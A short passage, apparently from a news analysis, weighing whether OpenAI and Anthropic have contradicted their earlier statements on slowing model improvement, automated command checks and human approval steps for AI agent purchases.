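Neither company has strictly contradicted itself. Altman agreed to slow the improvement of models, and a Dot can run on an existing model. Anthropic could add that its automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But the September statements are not consent to an approval rule, and OpenAI already expects to relax its own approval step for purchases.
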